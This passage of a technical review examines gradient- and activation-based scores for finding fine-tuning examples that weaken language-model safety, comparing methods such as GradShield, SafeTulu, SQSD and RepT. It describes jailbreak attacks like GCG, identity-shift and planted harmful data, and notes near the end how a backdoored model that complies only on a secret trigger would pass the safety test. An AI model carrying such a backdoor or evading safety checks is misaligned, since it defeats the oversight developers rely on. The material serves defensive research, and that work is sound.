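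Gradients from an already trained model can also fail because of individual tokens, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so that only their documents could have taught the model the answers. In one setting, 50 documents taught each of 50 facts, and an equal number of distractors imitated the wording of the test questions. They measured how many of a fact's 50 documents were among the 50 highest-scoring documents.

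The ordinary dot product found 1% of them, which is what random guessing would achieve. The problem was that the model already predicted the informative tokens confidently. For a token with probability p, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

so at a probability of 0.99 only a hundredth of the gradient on the right remains. Using the log-odds loss on the right removes the factor 1 − p and raised recall to 35%. Keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 30%. Together, the two changes raised it to 100%.

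This repair makes the score a worse estimate of the next update's effect. Training on a token the model already predicts well changes the model very little, and the factor 1 − p correctly accounts for that. The document had its main effect earlier in training, before the model had learned the fact, and gradients from the trained model no longer reflect that effect. Computing scores at the initial weights, as GradShield does, avoids much of this problem for behaviour the model hasn't yet learned.

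Yu and colleagues also tried the log-odds loss on an existing collection of real facts, where they did retrain models to check the scores. This loss improved the results for every method they tested there, including the plain dot product, by a factor of up to 4.9.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining to establish which data should score highly. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical construction. Removing sentences with words such as "anymore", which usually need a negation, lowered the largest model's accuracy on that construction from 86% to 54%. They then took each test question that only the model trained on all the data got right, and looked for the removed sentences among the ten that scored highest for that question.

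The best method had a success rate of 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts about the world, no method exceeded 35%. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three methods, and the other two both corrected for curvature.

A sentence outside the expected group can still deserve a high score. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", and many of the unexpected high scorers had this kind of partial connection. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed, so their results don't show how much the rankings would vary between runs. For safety, it would be even harder to decide in advance which examples should score highly, because harmless-looking examples can weaken refusals.

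### Predicting changes in safety

Qi and colleagues tested a first-order prediction of safety itself in their work on ASCENT. At several points while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on four tasks, they moved the weights in a chosen direction. They then compared the predicted change in safety with the actual change on 100 harmful prompts that they hadn't used to compute the gradient.

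Qi and colleagues tested three directions built from the 32 largest components of the safety gradient in each weight matrix. One was the direction that ASCENT uses to make a model safer, and the other two were random combinations of the components. They tried each direction and its reverse at four sizes. Llama Guard and GPT-4o graded the answers separately.

| Size relative to ASCENT's usual update | Correlation, Llama Guard | Correct sign, Llama Guard | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correct sign, GPT-4o |
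|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 97.4% | 0.90 | 94.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 96.2% | 0.88 | 92.8% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 94.3% | 0.84 | 90.6% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 85.7% | 0.68 | 80.9% |

The error bound given earlier for an imperfect safety gradient may help interpret the table. For an update of length ρ to one weight matrix, the bound is ρε + ½Lρ², where ε is the error in the gradient and L limits the curvature of the safety score. As the update grows, the first term stays constant relative to the predicted change, while the second term's relative size grows in proportion to ρ.

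The Llama Guard results roughly fit that pattern. For a correlation r, the ratio of unexplained to explained variation, in standard deviations, is √(1/r² − 1). This ratio rises only from 0.29 to 0.33 between the two smallest sizes, but nearly doubles from 0.43 to 0.83 between the two largest. So most of the error seems to come from a source that doesn't depend on size when updates are small, and from curvature when they are large.

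ASCENT's usual update has a length of 0.02 in each matrix. An Adam update that moved every weight in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by ASCENT's learning rate of 0.0000025 would have a length of about 0.01. The tested changes were therefore about as large as half to four such Adam updates in the same direction. They provide little evidence about whether a gradient from the start of fine-tuning still predicts safety several hundred updates later.

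The directions were also favourable because they all lie among the largest components of the safety gradient, so they tend to produce large changes in safety for their size. A training example's gradient mostly concerns its own task, and the part that affects safety may be small enough for errors to change its sign. Qi and colleagues also chose the weight changes directly and removed no training examples. Their test supports predicting a change in safety from a known change in weights, but it doesn't test whether a dot product correctly predicts how removing an example would change the final weights.

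### Removing an example and measuring safety

None of these experiments measures how a language model's safety score changes when a single example is removed from its training data. Deng and colleagues removed single examples but measured loss instead of safety, while Qi and colleagues measured safety without removing any examples. Hu and colleagues call direct estimation of the leave-one-out effect computationally infeasible and instead judge their score by how well it works as a filter.

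A less direct but seemingly feasible test would remove random subsets of examples instead of single ones, with the seed fixed and the average logit difference as the safety score. For the dataset of 1,100 examples, retraining 300 models would take about 124,000 updates, roughly a quarter of the number needed to leave out every example once. The same 300 models could be used to test GradShield's dot product, a version with Adam's rescaling and MAGIC's exact derivative. If the exact derivative predicted the outcomes well and the dot product didn't, the dot product's errors would come from using gradients from the initial weights or from ignoring later updates. If both failed, the likely cause would be that the examples' effects on safety aren't additive.

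## Filtering fine-tuning data by the score

Filtering experiments remove many high-scoring examples together, fine-tune on the rest and test whether the resulting model is safer. They take only a few training runs, so researchers can measure safety directly. The results are often impressive, but a score can work well as a filter even if it doesn't accurately estimate the effect of leaving out a single example.

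He et al. started this line of work in 2024 by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the examples with the highest scores, the reverse of filtering them out. Training on 100 of these examples did far more damage than training on 100 random ones. Their experiment with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, came closest to filtering because it also measured whether the model learned the task. The table gives attack success rate (ASR) and maths accuracy, with standard deviations over five runs in brackets.

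| 100 examples from GSM8K | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring | 53.4% (4.0) | 21.0% (2.0) |
| Random | 41.0% (17.5) | 21.0% (1.4) |
| Lowest-scoring | 19.4% (16.0) | 19.2% (1.7) |

Training on the lowest-scoring examples instead of random ones halved the attack success rate, though the results varied a lot between runs. It also lost most of the gain in accuracy, but that gain was small, since the model already scored 18.4% before fine-tuning.

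### Removing planted examples

GradShield uses the score to filter fine-tuning data. In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 harmful examples, filtered the mixture and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what was left. The harmful examples were openly harmful answers, toxic conversations and identity-shift examples, the three kinds described earlier. The table gives the ASR after each defence.

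| Defence | Harmful answers | Toxic conversations | Identity shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Llama Guard | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Adding 100 safety examples | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| GradShield | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

GradShield was the only one of these defences that worked well in all three cases, though in each case a simpler defence came close to it or beat it. Llama Guard, which uses only the text, caught most of the openly harmful answers. Adding 100 safety examples without any filtering nearly solved the identity-shift problem.

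Filtering did little harm to task performance. Models trained on the filtered data wrote summaries that overlapped with the reference summaries as much as those from models trained on unfiltered data. Hu and colleagues also replaced the dialogues with news classification, maths and two sets of science questions. With these datasets, filtering reduced ASR from 0.96–0.99 to at most 0.05, while accuracy on 100 test questions changed by between −3 and +4 percentage points.

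### Choosing the threshold

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers doesn't know how many harmful examples a dataset contains, so it can't simply remove a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. GradShield instead chooses a threshold from the distribution of the scores and removes every example above it. It fits one bell curve to the scores, then a mixture of two. If the mixture fits much better, the threshold is the highest score in the lower group. Otherwise it is the mean plus two standard deviations, which removes about 2.3% of a bell-shaped distribution.

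The mixture is necessary when much of the data is harmful. Suppose that every harmful example scores 1, every other example scores 0, and a share p is harmful. The mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the single-curve rule puts the threshold at

$$p+2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This exceeds 1 once p is above 0.2, and the rule then removes nothing.

After filtering, GradShield fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model and tests its safety and its performance on the task. If the model is still unsafe, the algorithm fits the curves again to the remaining examples and lowers the threshold. If the model is safe but performs too poorly on the task, the algorithm raises the threshold. After a set number of failed attempts, the company rejects the dataset.

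Hu and colleagues tested this procedure on datasets of 1,000 examples with different shares of openly harmful answers.

| Harmful share | ASR, no filter | ASR, one round | ASR, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.01 | – |
| 30% | 0.98 | 0.02 | – |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.25 |

When 90% of the examples were harmful, the first round barely lowered the ASR, and the second left it at 0.25. The first round may still have removed many harmful examples. The top row shows that 100 harmful examples among 900 harmless ones are enough for an ASR of 0.95, so a filter could remove hundreds of the 900 harmful examples here with no visible effect, and it has to catch nearly all of them to lower the ASR much.

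### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

Planted examples are easier to find than the examples that weaken safety in an ordinary instruction set, where nobody knows which ones are responsible. *Follow the Gradient*, published in October 2026, describes a test on Tulu 3. The researchers used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to score the examples, then removed the 20% (about 188,000) whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers. They fine-tuned four larger models on the remaining data, which they called SafeTulu.

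The main safety test was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated attack that appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts it step by step to make the model more likely to comply. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three fine-tuning runs.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
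| 20% removed at random | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| 20% removed by an AI judge | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' score | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu did best with every model. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of "up to 22%", is the relative fall for Qwen, or 10.7 percentage points. The 8-billion-weight Llama had a larger relative fall of 40%, but this was only 4.7 points, and removing data at random produced a fall of 2 points. On a second attack, which leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns, SafeTulu lowered the success rate by 3 to 7 points. Scores on tests of knowledge, coding and maths mostly stayed close to those of the unfiltered models.

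These gains are much smaller than GradShield's, though the tests aren't comparable. Hu and colleagues tested GradShield with plain harmful requests, which are easier for a model to refuse than an optimised attack. Their datasets also contained a distinct group of harmful examples, and removing that group could solve nearly the whole problem.

Removing too much data undid the benefit. For Llama 3.2 1B, GCG's success rate fell from 38.0% to 35.0%, 33.7% and 30.3% as the share removed rose to 5%, 10% and 20%, but it rose to 39.0% when 40% was removed. The examples ranked between 20% and 40% therefore probably made the model more resistant to GCG as a group, at least once the top 20% had been removed.

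Some examples in the top 20% may also have been protecting the model's safety. The filter removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets made for safety training, twice the average rate, and at least one of the removed examples was a plain refusal of an illegal request. The target contained only unsafe answers and did not subtract refusals, so examples about harmful subjects could score highly whether they complied or refused. The AI judge removed similar shares of these subsets, presumably for the same reason.

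### Ranking the whole dataset

Wang and colleagues tested the whole ranking, rather than the single cut-off that a filter tests, by fine-tuning a separate model on each of five risk levels. If the ranking is good, ASR should fall steadily from high at the riskiest level to low at the safest. They used three models and two datasets, and tried their own method, SQSD, with two unsafe directions. This gave 12 settings for SQSD and six for each of the other methods.

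| Method | Information used | Average ASR gap, riskiest minus safest | Settings with a steady fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD | Gradients | 49.9 points | 10 of 12 |
| Reward model | Text of the example | 43.8 points | 1 of 6 |
| LARF | Activations | 33.8 points | 0 of 6 |
| He and colleagues | Gradients | 6.7 points | 1 of 6 |

The reward model separated the riskiest and safest levels nearly as well as SQSD did. This is surprising because it was trained to judge how safe an answer is from the text alone, and the data contains little that is openly harmful. It ordered the middle levels less well. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, ASR from the riskiest level to the safest was 59.8%, 14.9%, 4.6%, 13.8% and 5.5%. Someone who only wants to discard the riskiest fifth of a dataset may not need to compute gradients.

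The score from He and colleagues did badly here, but the comparison may be unfair. Wang and colleagues subtracted two refusal averages instead of one, so the part that refusals share with harmful answers doesn't cancel and instead counts against an example.

The results show how each group on its own changes the original model. Removing a group from the full dataset can have a quite different effect, and none of these models were trained that way.

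### Why a good filter can be a poor estimate

To be useful for filtering, a score only needs to separate harmful examples from harmless ones. Suppose that 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples each get their group's average score plus random noise, and that the averages are four standard deviations of noise apart. A threshold halfway between them removes about 98 of the harmful examples and 23 of the harmless ones. The correlation between score and group membership is about 0.75 across the dataset. But the ranking within each group is random, so the score can't be used to tell which harmful example did the most damage, or how much.

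The leave-one-out effects of a group's members can also poorly predict the effect of removing the whole group. For example, a dataset might contain two near copies, A and B, either of which is enough to teach the model an obedient persona. The persona lowers the refusal rate by 0.65. A third example, C, lowers the rate by 0.05 independently of the persona. Without any of the three, the rate would be 0.90.

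| Examples removed | Refusal rate | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | – |
| A | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| A and C | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| A and B | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| A, B and C | 0.90 | 0.70 |

A developer who knew every leave-one-out effect exactly would remove C and keep both A and B. For a dataset D, the effect of removing A and B together is

$$S(D_{\setminus AB})-S(D)=\mathrm{LOO}(A)+\mathrm{LOO}(B)+I(A,B)$$

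where S now means the safety score after training on the given dataset, and I is the interaction:

$$I(A,B)=S(D_{\setminus AB})-S(D_{\setminus A})-S(D_{\setminus B})+S(D)$$

Here both leave-one-out effects are zero, and the interaction is 0.85 − 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.65, the entire improvement. Larger groups can also have interactions among three or more examples.

Adding the separate effects of removing A and B can also overestimate the effect of removing both. If the model learned the persona only when it saw both A and B, removing either one would improve the refusal rate by 0.65. Adding the two effects would give a predicted improvement of 1.30, which is impossible because a rate can't exceed 1.

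Adding up dot products ignores interactions between examples, since each example's score depends only on that example, the safety gradient and the starting weights. This helps when data is redundant, as it did with the 50 copies. A and B would both get high scores, so a filter would remove both.

GradShield's most striking result, the fall from 0.98 to 0.01, probably depended on this. The 100 harmful examples were so redundant that their leave-one-out effects were probably close to zero, in which case a perfect estimate of those effects would have been useless for filtering. The score worked because it gave these examples high values anyway, so the experiment is little evidence that the score estimates leave-one-out effects accurately.

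Filtering provides some evidence that the score gets the direction of an example's effect right. If high scores were unrelated to harm, removing the top 20% of Tulu 3 should have worked no better than removing 20% at random. Supporting the estimate itself would require a test on many random subsets, like those described earlier, and none of these filtering studies ran one.

### Form and content

The score may not measure leave-one-out effects very well, and it often seems to reflect the form of the answer instead. When He and colleagues used harmful answers about illegal activities as the reference, 45 of the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples were requests for lists. With hate speech as the reference, 32 of the top 100 were maths or unit-conversion questions.

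*Follow the Gradient* reports some odder patterns. In one collection of maths solutions, the filter removed those containing Python error messages about 1.7 times as often as the rest. In other collections it tended to remove simple requests to write a Python function and arithmetic told as a story, and to keep solutions that set up equations. The removed examples included a user's "hi" and a chatbot's greeting in reply. The researchers suggest that direct, immediately helpful answers may reinforce a general habit of complying. That explanation doesn't fit well with a collection of coding examples, where the filter more often removed general discussion of software architecture and was slightly more likely to keep answers with runnable code. The researchers call the patterns suggestive and haven't tested whether, for example, removing only the error messages would make a model safer.

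Kim, Jung and colleagues separated form from content directly in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (September 2026). They rewrote five question-answering benchmarks, covering subjects such as trivia, maths and code, in seven answer formats, including true/false, multiple choice and JSON (a structured data format). This gave 35 datasets, one for each combination of benchmark and format. They then measured how similar the gradients were between datasets.

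Individual gradients are noisy, which lowers their average similarity even when two datasets push a model in the same direction. Kim and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the average cosine similarity between datasets A and B by a measure of how consistent each one is:

$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

where c_A and c_B are the average similarities between different examples within each dataset. If the similarity within each dataset is 0.1 and the similarity between them is 0.04, the corrected value is 0.4.

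They found roughly this value for datasets with different questions in the same format, and about zero for the same questions in different types of format. The pattern held for models from four families with 1 to 13 billion weights, and from early in pretraining onwards. It also appeared in the data that LESS had selected for real use. Examples with single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in its selection for a multiple-choice benchmark as in the pool.

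Harmful answers are often numbered instructions, so when a safety score uses a set of them as its reference, a harmless recipe could score highly just because it is also a numbered list.

But the format itself may do the damage. He et al. took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by adding "1." at the start. The ASR after fine-tuning rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, with standard deviations of 8.6 and 5.4 points. The questions were the same, and the leave-one-out effect covers damage from any cause, including formatting, so a score that ranked the lists higher would have been right. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen list examples gave an ASR of 39.4%, and on randomly chosen maths examples 56.3%.

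So Kim and colleagues' finding casts more doubt on the idea that the score finds examples with harmful meaning than on the filter itself. They make a similar point about their own results, noting that choosing data in the target's format often improves benchmark scores. Their experiment also included no refusals and didn't measure safety.

Two results suggest that the score may pick up something besides form. GSM8K contains only maths word problems, yet He and colleagues' score still separated a more harmful set of 100 examples from a less harmful set of 100. When Hu and colleagues tested harmful answers that began "I can help with this", filtering still reduced ASR from 1.00 to 0.07.

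The insecure-code test in *Follow the Gradient* is a stricter control because its 6,000 secure and 6,000 insecure programs closely match in form. The reference was again a set of harmful answers from models that had become broadly misaligned after training on the insecure code. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a random insecure program scores higher than a random secure one.

| Model used for the gradients | Before training on insecure code | After training on insecure code | After, with the other model's harmful answers |
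|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

The Mistral result is strong evidence of a link that form can't easily explain, but it appeared only after the model had become unsafe. A developer deciding which examples to remove would be using the original model. With that model the AUC was below 0.5, so a filter would have done slightly worse than guessing. For Qwen, switching to Mistral's harmful answers completely reversed the ranking. The method may help trace a known problem to its source, but this test gives little reason to expect that filtering by the score would prevent one.

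*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared gradients from two datasets with identical answers. In one, users asked for code and got insecure code without warning. In the other, users asked for insecure examples for teaching or research. Earlier work had found that the first kind of training causes broad misalignment and the second doesn't. In a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, gradients within each dataset were often similar, while gradients from different datasets were often unrelated or opposed. Gradients therefore depend on more than the form of the answer.

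The gradients may look opposed only because Giordani subtracted their mean before comparing them. If that mean was taken over both datasets, two groups of equal size end up with exactly opposite averages, however similar they were at first. For example, group averages of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their mean of (1, 0) changes it to −1. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the two datasets have distinguishable gradients. The wording of the requests also differed, so the gradients may reflect that wording as much as the user's intent. The gradients covered only one layer's attention weights.

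A more direct experiment would take the lists that a filter flags, rewrite them as prose with the same information, then rescore them and retrain on them. If the ASR fell along with the scores, the score would be detecting a format that makes the model less safe. If only the scores fell, the score would be responding to the list format even though it doesn't raise the ASR.

### Scores based on activations

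An activation score measures how similar an example's activations, the model's internal representations of it, are to those of harmful answers. It requires no gradients and sometimes works better than a gradient score. In He and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples with the highest activation scores gave an ASR of 71.0%, compared with 66.5% for the gradient score. On Dolly, however, the activation score gave an ASR of 31.8%, compared with 53.3% for the gradient score. On GSM8K, the 100 examples with the highest activation scores gave a lower ASR (18.3%) than the 100 with the lowest (47.3%).

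LARF, the activation method in Wang and colleagues' comparison, was just as uneven. It produced the largest gap of any method, from 84.2% to 1.1% for Qwen3-8B on Dolly, but for Llama-2-7B-Chat its riskiest and safest levels were about equally harmless. This may be because activations describe how a model represents a text, which is often but not necessarily related to how training on the text would change the model.

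Activation methods look much better at finding planted data. Li and colleagues mixed 250 harmful examples into 4,750 ordinary ones, then compared how well RepT, their activation-based method, and gradient scores traced harmful answers back to the training data. In a second test, they planted 250 backdoor examples, in which the token "TY" at the start of a prompt changes the sentiment of the answer. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for three models. This area is 1 if every planted example ranks above every other example, and about 0.05 if the order is random.

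| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| RepT | 0.997–1.000 | 1.000 |
| LESS | 0.591–0.728 | 0.048–0.113 |
| TracIn | 0.117–0.261 | 0.049–0.066 |

RepT's results were close to perfect, and the gradient methods were hardly better than chance on backdoors. But the task suited a similarity measure like RepT, because the harmful test questions came from the same collection as the planted examples and every backdoor test prompt contained the planted prompts' trigger. Harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals don't have to resemble the bad answers they lead to. RepT also has to start from a bad answer that someone has already seen.

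### Harm that the safety test misses

GradShield relies on its safety test to determine whether to filter at all and when to stop. Hu and colleagues assume that the test accurately reflects how safe the model is, and they explicitly exclude backdoors and attacks that hide harmful requests in a cipher.

A model with a backdoor can refuse every ordinary harmful request and comply only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Such a model would pass GradShield's first safety test, so GradShield would return it to the customer without scoring any examples. Scoring the data might not help either, because the safety gradient is computed on a harmful prompt without the trigger, and a backdoor example may not change how the model answers that prompt.

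Less deliberate failures could get through the same way. Hu and colleagues' test questions were all direct requests for harmful help. If fine-tuning data made the model give dangerous medical advice, for example, but the model still refused those requests, the data would pass the test and the filter would never run.
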